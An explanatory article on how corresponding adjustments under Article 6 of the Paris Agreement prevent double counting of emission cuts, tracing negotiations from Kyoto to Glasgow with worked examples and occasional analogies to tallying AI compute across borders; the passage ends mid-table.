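# Corresponding adjustments under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, and what they teach about counting AI compute across borders

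## How one emission cut can be counted twice

A corresponding adjustment is a pair of bookkeeping entries that governments make under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. When one country pays for an emission cut in another and wants to count it, the country where the cut took place adds the tonnes back to its emissions balance (the total it compares with its climate target), and the country that paid subtracts the same number from its own. If they don't make these entries, both countries can count the same cut toward their targets without misreporting anything.

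### Targets and inventories

The *Paris Agreement*, adopted under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), requires each Party (a state that has joined, or the European Union) to prepare a nationally determined contribution (NDC). An NDC is a climate target or plan that the Party sets for itself. Each Party must submit a new one every five years, and each should go further than the last. The treaty obliges a Party to pursue measures aimed at its target, but not to meet it, so much of the pressure on a government comes from public comparison of what it promised with what it reports. By 18 November 2026, 167 Parties had communicated their new NDCs, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that month's climate conference in Antalya.

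Some NDCs set a level of greenhouse gas emissions, some set a share of renewable energy, and some describe policies without a number. The example below assumes targets in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale, because such targets are the simplest to account for.

To check its emissions against such a target, a country compiles a national inventory, a set of yearly estimates of the greenhouse gases that human activity adds to or removes from the air. Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction to National GHG Inventories*, set out the common concepts in guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. An inventory covers the national territory and the offshore areas under the country's jurisdiction. Where emissions are hard to assign by territory, the guidelines set a rule. Emissions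 from road fuel count in the country that sells it, because sales statistics are better than any record of where people drive. A lorry that fills its tank in Luxembourg and crosses France therefore adds to Luxembourg's inventory. Countries report emissions from international shipping and aviation fuel separately and leave them out of their national totals.

If France counted the lorry's emissions by where it drove and Luxembourg by where it filled up, both countries would count the same diesel. If they swapped conventions, neither would count it. As long as all countries follow the same rules, the inventories themselves should neither overlap nor leave gaps.

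Double counting is possible because a country's inventory records where emissions happen but not who paid to reduce them. If a coal plant closes because a foreign government financed a wind farm nearby, the host country's inventory falls by as much as it would have if the host had paid for the wind farm itself.

### Why a government would pay for a cut abroad

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but the cost of avoiding it varies widely by location. *Pocket Guide to Article 6 under the Paris Agreement* (Michaelowa, Samaniego and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the basic case for international carbon markets, in which the buyer reaches its target more cheaply and the seller earns revenue, some of which it can put into further cuts.

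Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions costs 20 dollars in country A and 80 dollars in country B, and B agrees to pay A 50 dollars per tonne. For 5 million tonnes, B pays 250 million dollars instead of the 400 million that the same cuts would have cost at home. A spends 100 million making the cuts, so each country comes out 150 million dollars ahead. B's government could in principle spend some of its saving on a tougher target, but nothing in the trade guarantees that it will.

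In Article 6 terms, A is the host country, where the cut takes place, and B is the using country, which counts the cut towards its own NDC. The cut is called a mitigation outcome. Once the host authorizes its use by another country or for some other international purpose, it becomes an internationally transferred mitigation outcome (ITMO).

The presidency of COP30, the 2025 climate conference, said 89 percent of Parties planned voluntary cooperation under Article 6, citing a UN synthesis of new national climate plans (NDCs). A fact sheet from Carbon Mechanisms found a lower share, with 50 of 96 Parties open to Article 6. Of those, 38 intended to use it and twelve stated that they already did. The difference probably depends largely on how generously one reads the plans, and the twelve Parties that report already using Article 6 are the firmest part of either count.

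### Two countries and five million tonnes

Suppose the project that B pays for in A is a wind farm that replaces a coal plant. The Environmental Defense Fund (2018), an American environmental group, used this example when negotiators were still arguing over the rules. A would have emitted 105 million tonnes in the year without the wind farm, but emits 100 million with it. B emits 60 million tonnes.

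A reports its inventory figure of 100 million tonnes. B's inventory figure is 60 million, but B subtracts the 5 million tonnes of reductions it bought and reports 55 million.

| | Emitted (million tonnes) | Reported against the NDC (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Country A (host) | 100 | 100 |
| Country B (user) | 60 | 55 |
| Total | 160 | 155 |

The reported total is 155 million tonnes, but 160 million tonnes enter the atmosphere. The totals differ by 5 million tonnes because the wind farm's reductions were counted twice, once in A's inventory and once through B's purchase.

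Suppose A had promised to emit no more than 100 million tonnes and B no more than 55 million. Both governments would announce success because their emissions would total 155 million tonnes on paper, but together they would actually have emitted 5 million more. *Double counting and the Paris Agreement rulebook* (Schneider, Duan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test for any accounting system: trading reductions should not leave total emissions higher than they would have been if every participant had met its target individually.

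Host countries also have an incentive to keep counting the cuts they sell. In an honest trade, A gives up the right to count the 5 million tonnes. If it needed them for its own target, it has to find other cuts, which may be more expensive, and it should weigh that cost against the sale price. If a host sells the tonnes but keeps counting them, it avoids that cost and still gets the money. The buyer has little reason to object, since its own report looks the same either way.

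The possible scale of this double counting is uncertain. A handbook from the Environmental Defense Fund refers to analyses in which it could cancel the entire climate benefit of all NDCs. That is best read as an upper bound, because it would require a very large volume of trade with hardly any countries adjusting. *Addressing the risk of double counting emission reductions under the UNFCCC* (Schneider, Kollmuss and Lazarus, 2014) gathers earlier projections from other studies, based on countries' voluntary pledges for 2020. These ranged from 400 million to more than 1 billion tonnes by that year if trade grew and hosts did not adjust. Even the lowest projection is four times what country A emits in a year.

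According to the same paper, the double count occurs only if the cut falls within the scope of the host's target, the cut shows up in the host's inventory, the host fails to account for the tonnes it sold, and somebody else uses those tonnes towards a target. If any one of these conditions is missing, there is no double count, sometimes by accident. For example, a country with a crude inventory may estimate the nitrous oxide from its nitric acid plants by multiplying output by a standard factor. A filter that removes most of the gas would then not change the official figure. If A's 5 million tonnes had come from filters like that, A would have gone on reporting 105, B would have reported 55, and the sum would have been 160, which is correct.

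This example assumes that the cut was real, meaning that A would have emitted 105 million tonnes without B's money. Additionality, as specialists call this condition, is hard to verify because nobody can observe what A would have emitted without the wind farm. It is also separate from double counting, so a credit can fail to be additional without being counted twice, or the reverse.

### Claiming, issuing and using twice

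A and B's case is an example of double claiming, in which two countries each take credit for the same reduction, one through its inventory and the other through a purchase. *What makes a high-quality carbon credit?* (Schneider, Healy and colleagues, 2020), a guide for buyers, uses a broader definition in which the second claimant can be any entity that uses the credit, such as a company.

Double issuance happens earlier, when more than one carbon credit is created for the same tonne. A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne reduced or removed, issued by a crediting programme, the organisation that checks projects. With biofuel, for example, both the firm that makes the fuel and the bus company that burns it can argue that they replaced diesel. If both apply, one tonne yields two credits. The Clean Development Mechanism, the UN crediting scheme under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, had this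 problem. In 2006 its board made the consumer of the fuel the default claimant. A producer could claim only if it brought its customers into the project, ensured that they did not claim as well, and tracked the fuel until it was burned. This prevented double issuance but required a lot of paperwork, and it was hardly workable for a producer with thousands of customers at petrol stations.

Double use means counting a single, properly issued credit twice. A government might count a credit toward its target in one year and, because nobody had cancelled it, count it again in another.

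The 2014 paper listed a fourth form, double purpose, in which a rich country counts the emission cuts it buys towards its emissions target and the money it spends on them towards its climate finance pledge. This does not directly change anyone's emissions total, and the later guides leave it out.

Each of these errors needs its own remedy. The remedy for double use is a registry, an electronic ledger that gives every credit a serial number and records who holds it and when it leaves circulation. Once a registry marks a credit as cancelled, nobody should be able to use it again. Registries also help against double issuance, but only partly, because two credits for the same tonne of biofuel savings carry different serial numbers and each looks valid. To catch them, the programmes need project identifiers that work across registries, as Michaelowa and colleagues recommend, and rules like the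 biofuel one about who may claim.

Double claiming is the form of double counting that a corresponding adjustment addresses, and a registry alone cannot prevent it. A perfect registry between A and B would show 5 million credits leaving A, arriving in B and leaving circulation when B uses them, with every serial number accounted for. A's inventory would still be 100, because it measures emissions from power plants and has no connection to the credits. Only an entry in A's own balance changes the figure that A holds against its target. This arithmetic supports Schneider and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that tracking was useful but insufficient. They were responding to governments that had often argued in the negotiations that consistent tracking was the crucial element.

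The adjustment can also miss some credits. If a second programme has issued another 5 million credits for the same wind farm, and A knows only about the first batch, A's entry covers only that batch and the second stays on the market without an adjustment.

Double counting is harder to spot when countries share an electricity grid. The 2014 paper describes the Southern African Power Pool, a power system shared by nine countries. South Africa, which relied heavily on coal, was the only one with a quantified climate pledge at the time, and most of the others ran mainly on hydropower. Say one of those neighbours builds a renewable plant, exports the electricity to South Africa and sells the credits to a buyer in Europe. South Africa's coal plants burn less, so its emissions inventory falls, and the European buyer subtracts the same tonnes. South Africa has no reason to make an entry because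 it sold no credits, and the neighbour that sold them has no target and therefore no balance to adjust.

The Paris Agreement eases this problem because the neighbour now has an NDC too. If its NDC gives it an emissions balance and it adds the tonnes there, the three countries' figures sum correctly. But the neighbour's balance then rises for a cut that appeared in another country's inventory. The world total can therefore be correct while the split between countries is unfair, and a government that notices this may well decide not to sell.

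Article 4 of the Paris Agreement requires Parties to avoid double counting when they account for their NDCs, and Article 6 requires "robust accounting" from those that trade. Article 6 also sets up a UN-supervised crediting mechanism, under which the host may not use a reduction towards its NDC if another Party has used it towards its own. The Parties left the practical details to later guidance, which took them another six years to agree on.

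Computing power for artificial intelligence raises a similar counting problem. A data centre in one state may rent its AI chips over the internet to firms in another. Counting by location adds the capacity to the first state's total, while counting by user adds it to the second's. If each government picks its own method, the same chips can appear in both totals, or in neither if the first government excludes chips used by foreigners and the second excludes chips located abroad.

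## From the Kyoto Protocol to the Madrid deadlock, 1997–2019

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol let countries trade emission cuts with little risk of double claiming, because every seller either had a fixed allowance that shrank with each sale or had no target. The Paris Agreement gave nearly every country a target but no fixed allowance, and governments then spent years arguing over what should replace Kyoto's safeguard.

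### Kyoto's two kinds of seller

Kyoto set legally binding emissions limits for most industrialised countries. A country's allowance for 2008 to 2012 was a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, multiplied by five. If it emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a limit of 92 percent, it received 460 million units, each covering one tonne. When the period ended, it had to hold one unit for every tonne in its inventory.

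A country that sold 10 million of those units had 450 million left, and the buyer had 10 million more. The sum of the allowances stayed the same, so the sale couldn't raise the total these countries were allowed to emit. Joint Implementation, Kyoto's scheme for projects in countries with targets, followed the same principle, because the host converted units from its own allowance into the buyer's credits and its allowance shrank by that amount.

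Developing countries had no emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol. The credits they sold through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) were new units, which buyers added to their allowances without anyone subtracting them elsewhere. Michaelowa, Espelage and Müller (2019), in *Negotiating cooperation under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement*, explain that the sellers had no mitigation obligations and "therefore nothing to account for". Each credit raised the total that industrialised countries could emit, and a real emission cut in the host country was supposed to offset the increase.

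The wind farm that country B paid for in country A shows why this worked under Kyoto and later stopped working. As before, A emits 105 million tonnes without the wind farm and 100 million with it, and B emits 60 million against a limit of 55 million.

| | A's limit | Total if A and B act alone | Total with the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, A has no target | none | 105 + 55 = 160 | 100 + 60 = 160 |
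| Paris, A makes no adjustment | 100 | 100 + 55 = 155 | 100 + 60 = 160 |
| Paris, A adjusts | 100 | 100 + 55 = 155 | 95 + 60 = 155 |

(All figures in million tonnes.)

In the first row, the trade only moves 5 million tonnes of emissions from A to B. In the second row, A uses the same wind farm to reach its own target, so it does not make the 5 million tonnes of cuts it would otherwise have made itself. In the third row, the adjustment requires A to make those cuts. Whether the same credit does harm depends on whether the seller has a target. Likewise, counting an AI chip in two states' tallies matters mainly if both states measure their tallies against something, such as a limit.

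Kyoto's accounts balanced, but many of the units in them were worth little. According to Carbon Brief's *How 'Article 6' carbon markets could 'make or break' the Paris Agreement* (2019), CDM projects had generated credits for about 2 billion tonnes, 85 percent of them from China, India, South Korea, Brazil and Mexico. By 2019 a credit cost about 20 cents. Analysts believed that most of the cuts would have happened anyway, because they were profitable without credits or the law already required them. The trade in allowances had a similar weakness, because the former Soviet economies had shrunk after 1990 and needed far fewer units than Kyoto gave them. Weak targets elsewhere added to the surplus, and about 15 billion tonnes of allowances were still unused in 2019. Critics called this surplus "hot air", and no check for double counting would have caught it.

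### What Paris and Katowice settled

Governments began negotiating a successor to Kyoto in 2010, but the talks on markets stalled for several years. Michaelowa and colleagues call it a big surprise that the Paris Agreement contained a whole article on markets. Negotiators reached agreement partly by choosing words that countries with opposite aims could accept.

Article 6.2, which covers trades between countries, requires robust accounting. The phrase "corresponding adjustment" comes from paragraph 36 of decision 1/CP.21, which governments adopted at the same conference as the Paris Agreement, and does not appear in Article 6 itself. Paragraph 36 called for accounting guidance based on a corresponding adjustment to the emissions and removals that each country's NDC covers.

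Article 6.4 created the UN-supervised mechanism to succeed the CDM. Its subparagraph (c) says the host country "will benefit" from projects whose emission reductions "can also be used by another Party". Article 6.5 then bars both countries from using the same reduction towards their NDCs. Brazil relied on subparagraph (c) to argue that a host need not adjust, and the European Union strongly disagreed. Negotiators had fought over that wording until the last stages of the Paris conference, so the ambiguity is unlikely to have been an oversight.

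In December 2018, in Katowice, Poland, governments agreed on almost all the detailed rules for the Paris Agreement. Paragraph 77(d) of decision 18/CMA.1, the decision on reporting, requires a country that trades in mitigation outcomes to report the emissions its NDC covers and an emissions balance. The balance is those emissions plus the outcomes the country first transferred to others, minus the outcomes it used. Carbon Mechanisms' *Climate Change Conference in Katowice* (2018), a German account, credits a broad alliance of rich and poor countries with getting this through. Brazil gave up its resistance only after last-minute interventions at the highest level, and the detailed market rules were postponed.

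Paragraph 77(d) was a weak fallback, although some governments thought it would let trading go ahead even without further rules. Michaelowa and colleagues point out that reporting would start only in 2024, that the paragraph set no minimum requirements for the projects, and that the Parties had agreed that any later decision on Article 6.2 would override it. The paragraph also called for adjustments when a country sold outcomes for "other purposes", but governments disagreed about whether that covered airlines and companies.

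The compromises made at Katowice did not last. Negotiators put square brackets around wording they haven't agreed on, and Carbon Brief counted 132 brackets in the Article 6 drafts at Katowice. After the next session, in Bonn in June 2019, there were 672. Kelley Kizzier, who had co-chaired the talks, explained that countries had made concessions because they expected a deal, and withdrew them when there was none.

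### Adjusting the target or the emissions

Paragraph 36 had left open which figure a country should adjust. The UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement*, a negotiating draft of 8 December 2018, listed four possibilities. The table applies them to A's sale of 5 million tonnes to B.

| Basis | Figure that changes | Country A (host) | Country B (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | The target, as an allowance | 100 → 95 | 55 → 60 |
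| Emissions | Emissions covered by the NDC | 100 → 105 | 60 → 55 |
| Emission reductions | Reductions achieved | 5 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
| Buffer registry | A separate account that starts at zero | 0 → +5 | 0 → −5 |

The sign of an adjustment depends on whether it is applied to a country's target or to its emissions. A seller subtracts from its target or adds to its emissions. This is easy to get wrong. Michaelowa and colleagues have the seller subtracting and the buyer adding in a sentence that defines adjustments to the emissions balance, although their worked table has the signs right.

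The first two methods give the same result. A misses its target by 5 million tonnes whether it compares emissions of 100 with a target of 95 or adjusted emissions of 105 with a target of 100. The dispute was over what else each method would commit a country to.

Adjusting the target continued Kyoto's system. Under the draft, each country that chose this basis would have calculated how many tonnes it could emit while meeting its NDC, multiplied that by the number of years and converted the result into units. If the total exceeded the country's average emissions in recent years, the country could have used the excess only at home. This was a sensible defence against another surplus of allowances. But many NDCs did not translate easily into a number of tonnes. Under Paris, each country also sets its own target, and some governments saw a rule that lowered it after every sale as international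 interference.

Adjusting emissions leaves a country's target unchanged. It also leaves the inventory unchanged, because the country adds or subtracts the amounts in a separate balance. This method had an advantage in the later talks because paragraph 77(d) already used it.

The buffer registry was partly a way to handle NDCs that weren't in tonnes. For example, two countries that traded megawatts of renewable capacity could record the net amount in a separate account and apply it to their targets later. Michaelowa and colleagues also discuss using the registry to account for emission cuts that the host country's target doesn't cover.

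### Cuts outside the target

Suppose A's NDC covers only carbon dioxide, and A sells B a cut in methane from its farms equivalent to 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The methane cut doesn't help A meet its target, so only B counts it. If A still had to adjust, its balance would rise from 100 to 105 million tonnes, and it would need to cut another 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Many developing countries objected that requiring this adjustment treated the sector as if their NDC already covered it.

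They were right about the accounting, but the argument for making them adjust anyway was about incentives. If country A can sell methane cuts freely as long as methane stays outside its NDC, it has a reason to keep methane out of the next one, even though the Paris Agreement expects countries to move towards economy-wide targets. Gilles Dufrasne of the campaign group Carbon Market Watch made this case to Carbon Brief. Dirk Forrister, who headed the International Emissions Trading Association, thought the sales could have the opposite effect, because they would bring money and expertise into sectors where a government couldn't yet measure emissions well.

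The options ranged from banning such sales to allowing them with no adjustment. One option would have withheld the credits until the host expanded its NDC. The Katowice draft also included a grace period, with adjustments starting in 2026, in 2031 or with the next NDC.

The buffer registry was a compromise that would make the sale visible without requiring A to make extra cuts elsewhere. A would record the 5 million tonnes in a shadow account, and its balance against the NDC would stay at 100. Proponents wanted to allow such credits only for projects that passed an additionality test. Michaelowa and colleagues note that the scheme requires accounting based on emissions, because emissions outside the NDC have no target to adjust. A public record would show how much A was selling from uncovered sectors, but it would do little by itself to make A bring those sectors into its NDC.

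Governments also disagreed about what "outside the NDC" meant. Most took it to mean sectors or gases that the NDC leaves out. Others also counted any project that goes beyond what the country needs to meet its target, even in a sector the NDC covers. Brazil based its case on this broader meaning.

### Brazil's case for an exemption

Brazil wanted host countries to make no adjustment when a credit from the UN mechanism was first transferred abroad, but to require one for later transfers. If Brazil sold a credit to Germany, Brazil would make no adjustment, but if Germany then sold it to the United Kingdom, Germany would have to make one. A Brazilian official defended the plan in a letter to the *Guardian*, writing that his country was "absolutely opposed to double-counting".

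José Miguez, a Brazilian climate expert, makes the argument most fully in *Article 6 para 4* (2019), slides for a talk in Oxford. He starts from the rule that the UN mechanism may credit only additional projects. He reasons that such a project can't be part of what the host country would do to meet its NDC, so selling the credits takes nothing away from the NDC.

Miguez also argues that emission reductions cannot be counted twice, because inventories never count them. A reduction is the difference between actual emissions and an estimate of what they would otherwise have been, while inventories record only actual emissions. A wind farm emits nothing, so an adjustment would add the emissions of a hypothetical coal plant to a record of real ones.

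He points out that Article 6.4 doesn't mention adjustments, and he calls Article 6.5 tautological if read literally. If Article 6.5 refers to credits, he says, Kyoto's transaction log, which tracked every unit, could already stop two countries from using the same credit. Finally, he argues that if every private project a government authorized made the country's own target harder to meet, the government would be wise to authorize none.

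A reduction counts even if the emissions inventory doesn't list it separately, because it lowers the total that country A compares with its target. Recording a transfer in a transaction log or any other registry doesn't change that total.

Additionality doesn't remove the need for an adjustment either. Suppose A's own policies would have brought it to exactly 100 million tonnes, as promised, and the wind farm takes it down to 95. This is the strongest case for Brazil's position, because the cut goes beyond the NDC. If A sells the 5 million tonnes and adds them back, it returns to 100 and still meets its target. Without the adjustment, it stays at 95 and can let emissions rise by 5 million tonnes elsewhere and still meet its target. Now suppose A's policies would have left it at 105. The wind farm brings it down to 100, and the adjustment returns it to 105. A must then still cut the 5 million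 tonnes it had promised to cut before anyone built the wind farm.

So an adjustment does not make the target harder to meet than it was without the project, provided the credits match the real cut. Miguez's complaint has more force if they don't. Suppose the UN body's method credits 5 million tonnes but the wind farm saves only 3 million. A's emissions fall from 105 to 102, the adjustment raises its balance to 107, and A has 7 million tonnes to cut instead of 5. The host has to make up for an error in a baseline that an international body approved. That is a risk for a government to weigh before it authorizes a project, but an exemption would let the error raise total emissions instead.

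Schneider and colleagues observed in 2019 that Brazil's rule would in effect keep Kyoto's accounting even though developing countries now had targets too. Most governments rejected it. The Arab Group and, at times, India supported Brazil, but they often kept quiet in the formal talks. Observers gave Carbon Brief different explanations for Brazil's persistence. Some thought it wanted to sell emission cuts and still count them, while others suspected the rule was a bargaining chip that Brazil could give up in return for permission to use old CDM credits. These were outsiders' guesses. At least some Brazilian officials probably believed the arguments in Miguez's slides, given how detailed they are.

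Brazil has since turned towards selling under the common rules. Climate Action Tracker's *Article 6 assessment* (2026) reports that the country had signed two bilateral agreements by June 2026 and could sell 200 million tonnes of reductions in 2035 alone, though it had no projects in the pipeline.

### Madrid, December 2019

Governments came closer to agreeing on the accounting at the 2019 climate conference in Madrid than the outcome suggests. Chile's presidency circulated a version of the UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* on the morning of 14 December. For NDCs measured in tonnes, it based the adjustment on emissions. Host countries would add the reductions they had authorized and first transferred, and the countries using reductions would subtract them. Hosts would also adjust for cuts outside their NDCs and for sales to airlines and other such buyers. None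 of these provisions was in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Saudi Arabia had been the most vocal opponent of the airline rule, arguing that aviation came under a separate treaty.

Three passages of the draft remained in brackets because negotiators had not agreed on them. The first was about whether the host alone would determine which other purposes counted. The second was about whether countries had to ensure that their trading did not lead to a net increase in emissions. The third was about whether a country whose NDC used a different unit from the outcomes it traded should adjust only the part of its NDC that the outcomes came from. The draft also left unit conversion and any limits on trading to later work.

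The same text classed credits from the UN mechanism as ITMOs "when they are internationally transferred", which went against Brazil's exemption but left some room for argument. Governments had disagreed about whether a credit's first move, from the mechanism's own registry to a buyer, was an international transfer. Those who favoured the exemption said it was not.

Governments also disagreed about whether old credits and allowances should count. Brazil and India wanted to carry CDM credits over into the new system, and Australia wanted to use its surplus Kyoto allowances. The UN climate secretariat estimated that between 2.3 and 5.4 billion CDM credits could be available for the years up to 2020, and the upper figure is more than the EU emits in a year. Felipe De Leon, a negotiator for Costa Rica, told Carbon Brief that he could in principle accept some old credits in return for robust accounting.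 But he said that the next ten years would decide whether the world could still limit warming to 1.5°C, and that even a few hundred million tonnes of old credits would be too many. Governments were also divided over whether to charge a levy on trades under Article 6.2 to help poor countries adapt to climate change.

With the talks stuck, a group of countries published its own rules, the *San José Principles for High Ambition and Integrity in International Carbon Markets*, which it had drafted at a preparatory meeting in Costa Rica that October. Swissinfo's *Switzerland helps set standards for carbon markets as COP25 drags on* reported that 29 countries backed the principles when they were published on the Saturday, and the total soon passed 30. Besides Costa Rica and Switzerland, the group included Luxembourg, Paraguay, Peru, Vanuatu and the Cook Islands, according to Climate Home News' *Australia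 and Brazil carbon credits will put 1.5C out of reach*. Its members pledged to avoid double counting whatever the full conference decided. The principles couldn't bind Brazil or anyone else outside the group, but a buyer within it could refuse credits from a host country that wouldn't adjust.

The conference ended without rules for Article 6. Svenja Schulze, Germany's environment minister, had indicated halfway through that no deal would be better than a bad one, and NewClimate Institute's *The lack of consensus for international carbon market rules* agreed with her afterwards. But the delay left early traders with only the disputed reporting paragraph for guidance. In October 2020 the San José group became a formal coalition to press for strict rules at the next conference, in Glasgow, which the pandemic had postponed to November 2021.

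## Glasgow, 2021: what triggers an adjustment and how it is calculated

Governments adopted the missing rules for Article 6 in Glasgow on 13 November 2021. Decision 2/CMA.3 contains the guidance for trades between countries, and decision 3/CMA.3 contains the rules for the UN-supervised crediting mechanism. (The CMA is the yearly meeting of the Parties to the Paris Agreement.) The details of the corresponding adjustment are in a 40-paragraph annex to decision 2/CMA.3.

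### What countries may trade

Under the annex that the UNFCCC published after the conference, an ITMO must be "real, verified and additional" and represent mitigation from 2021 onward. It can be a reduction in emissions, a removal of greenhouse gases from the air, or a side benefit of a project with another purpose, such as the carbon absorbed by mangroves that a government plants to protect a coast from storms. Countries can measure ITMOs in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent or in another unit that fits their NDCs, such as megawatts of renewable capacity.

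The annex contains no test for "additional", so the requirement is looser than it sounds. The trading countries must describe how they set conservative baselines, below business-as-usual emissions, but they choose the methods themselves. Under the UN mechanism, an international Supervisory Body has to approve the methods. Governments also postponed deciding whether "emission avoidance" could count, and left the term undefined.

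A cut in emissions becomes an ITMO only if the host country authorizes its use, even if the cut is real, verified and additional. If the owner of A's wind farm sells certificates abroad without that authorization, A makes no entry and B may not subtract the tonnes from its emissions.

### Conditions for taking part

A government that wants to trade ITMOs must have joined the Paris Agreement, maintain an NDC, have arrangements for authorizing and tracking ITMOs, and have submitted its most recent national inventory report. Its trading must contribute to its NDC, to its long-term climate strategy if it has one, and to the goals of the Paris Agreement. The government shows that it meets these conditions in an initial report, normally due no later than the authorization.

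Some of these conditions are trivial. A government can prove that it has joined the Paris Agreement by linking to the UN's treaty database, according to the UNFCCC's *Article 6.2 Reference Manual* (2025), a non-binding guide by the treaty's secretariat. The inventory matters more, because the calculation of the adjusted balance starts from it. But the reports weren't due until the end of 2024, and until then governments could refer to older inventories.

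None of the conditions concerns how strict a country's target is, and the experts who review its Article 6 reports don't assess whether its NDC is adequate. A country with a very weak target can therefore sell as freely as one with a strict target.

### Authorization

When a government authorizes the use of a mitigation outcome, it commits to adjusting its own balance once the outcome is first transferred. Authorization is separate from project approval. Country A can license the wind farm, and even approve it for crediting, without giving up the right to count the emissions cut.

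A government may authorize use towards another country's NDC, use for "other international mitigation purposes", or both. The second category includes airlines' obligations and any other purpose the host government determines. This settled a point negotiators had left open in Madrid.

The Glasgow text required each country to file a copy of its authorization but didn't list what the authorization had to contain. Governments agreed on a list in 2024. Among other things, an authorization must now give its date and duration, the uses it covers, the years of the cuts and the event that counts as first transfer. If the government may change the authorization later, it must also explain when and how. The UNFCCC manual notes that each country still decides which institution signs and under what law.

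### First transfer

The host makes its entry at the first transfer. The use the host has authorized determines which event counts as the first transfer.

| Authorized use | What counts as the first transfer |
|---|---|
| Another country's NDC | The first international transfer of the mitigation outcome |
| Other international mitigation purposes | Authorization, issuance, or use or cancellation, whichever the host has specified |

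Sales to airlines and companies need a separate trigger, because the credit may never move to another country's account. An airline can buy a credit and cancel it in the same registry where the crediting programme issued it.

The host's choice of trigger affects how much risk it takes on. Suppose A authorizes credits for airlines in 2025, the cuts take place in 2026, the programme issues the credits in 2027, and an airline cancels some of them in 2029. If A chose authorization as the trigger, it must adjust for all the credits, including those that no airline ever uses. If it chose use or cancellation, it adjusts only for the ones the airline cancelled, but it won't know how many there are until 2029.

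Anyone who looks up the definition should check that they have the adopted text. The UNFCCC's *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* (2021), a draft from the last day of the talks, is almost identical but has an error in the definition. It refers to an outcome that a country has authorized for use towards an NDC "or for the first international transfer", so it does not identify which event is the first transfer. The adopted text corrects this and adds the calendar years, missing from the draft, for the entries of countries whose NDCs consist only of policies.

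Later transfers don't trigger an adjustment. If B resells its 5 million tonnes to country C, B makes no entry, and C subtracts the tonnes if it uses them. Brazil had proposed that credits from the UN mechanism trigger adjustments on later transfers but not on the first.

### The two entries

For an NDC in tonnes, the country starts with its emissions in the sectors and gases the NDC covers, minus removals, such as the carbon that forests absorb. It then adds the ITMOs it has authorized and first transferred, and subtracts those it has used towards its own target.

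adjusted balance = covered emissions + ITMOs first transferred − ITMOs used

With these entries, the example of the wind farm works out as follows.

| (million tonnes) | Emitted | First transferred | Used | Adjusted balance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (host) | 100 | +5 | 0 | 105 | 100 |
| Country B (user) | 60 | 0 | −5 | 55 | 55 |
| Total | 160 | +5 | −5 | 160 | 155 |

The balances now add up to the 160 million tonnes that the two countries emit. B has met its target. A is 5 million tonnes over its target and has to make those cuts elsewhere. If it does, its emissions fall to 95 million tonnes and its balance to 100 million, and the two countries together emit 155 million tonnes, the sum of their targets.

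The UNFCCC manual confirms that an adjustment changes only the separate balance, not the inventories. People sometimes describe it as a change to the inventories, including the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University in an otherwise correct summary.

A country can sell and buy in the same year. In the manual's example, a country emits 103 million tonnes in 2023, makes first transfers of 550,000 tonnes and uses 320,000, so its balance is 103.23 million. In 2030 it emits 90 million tonnes, makes first transfers of 380,000 and uses 500,000, so its balance is 89.88 million. Over the eight years, it transfers about 1 million tonnes more than it uses, so its total balance is higher than its total emissions by that amount.

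The host adds the tonnes in the year the cut took place, while the user subtracts them in the year it uses them, which may be different but must fall within the same NDC period. If A's cut dates from 2026 and B uses it in 2029, the combined balances are 5 million tonnes too high in 2026 and 5 million too low in 2029, but these errors cancel out over the whole period.

The first transfer can come years after the emissions cut, so a host country may also have to correct a balance it has already reported. The annex allows these corrections until the accounts for the period become final, on a date that governments had yet to set. Countries with a single-year target can also choose to average their entries or follow a trajectory, which further complicates the calculation.

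### Why the balances add up, and when they don't

The totals match in the example because the hosts' additions and the users' subtractions cancel out. Let E be the covered emissions of all countries together, T the ITMOs that hosts have first transferred, and U the ITMOs that countries have used towards their NDCs. The adjusted balances add up to E + T − U, which equals E if countries use every ITMO that hosts have transferred. This holds however many countries trade, and however many times an ITMO changes hands before someone uses it.

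Now suppose B buys 5 million tonnes but cancels 1 million of them, so nobody can use them. A still adds 5 million, but B subtracts only 4 million and has a balance of 56 million.

| (million tonnes) | Emitted | Adjusted balance, all 5 used | Adjusted balance, 4 used and 1 cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (host) | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Country B (user) | 60 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 160 | 160 | 161 |

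The accounts now overstate emissions by 1 million tonnes, and this is deliberate. To meet their targets, the two countries must bring their combined balances down to 155 million tonnes, so they can emit only 154 million. The cancelled million is a cut beyond what their targets require. Negotiators call this "overall mitigation in global emissions".

ITMOs that nobody has used by the end of the period have the same effect on the sum. The credits that airlines use do too, but these offset emissions from international flights, which national totals leave out.

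The annex encourages but does not require cancellation in trades between countries. It also encourages traders to contribute to the Adaptation Fund, an international fund that helps developing countries cope with climate change. Some governments wanted a compulsory levy for this purpose but didn't get one for trades between countries.

Both are mandatory for credits from the UN mechanism. When the registry issues these credits, it transfers 5 percent to the Adaptation Fund and cancels at least 2 percent. Suppose A's wind farm earns 5 million UN credits and A has authorized them. The fund receives 250,000, the registry cancels 100,000, and 4.65 million are left for buyers. If buyers take all of them, A adjusts for the full 5 million. For B to receive 5 million, the wind farm would have to earn about 5.38 million.

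### Targets in megawatts and other units

Paragraph 9 of the annex reverses the signs for countries that trade in units other than tonnes, such as megawatts of renewable capacity. A country wants low emissions but high renewable capacity, so a host that sells capacity has to subtract it.

adjusted indicator = reported level − ITMOs first transferred + ITMOs used

Say the host has promised 1,000 megawatts of renewable capacity and built exactly that, including 100 megawatts that the using country paid for. The using country has promised 500 megawatts and built 400 at home.

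| (megawatts) | Built | First transferred | Used | Adjusted indicator | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
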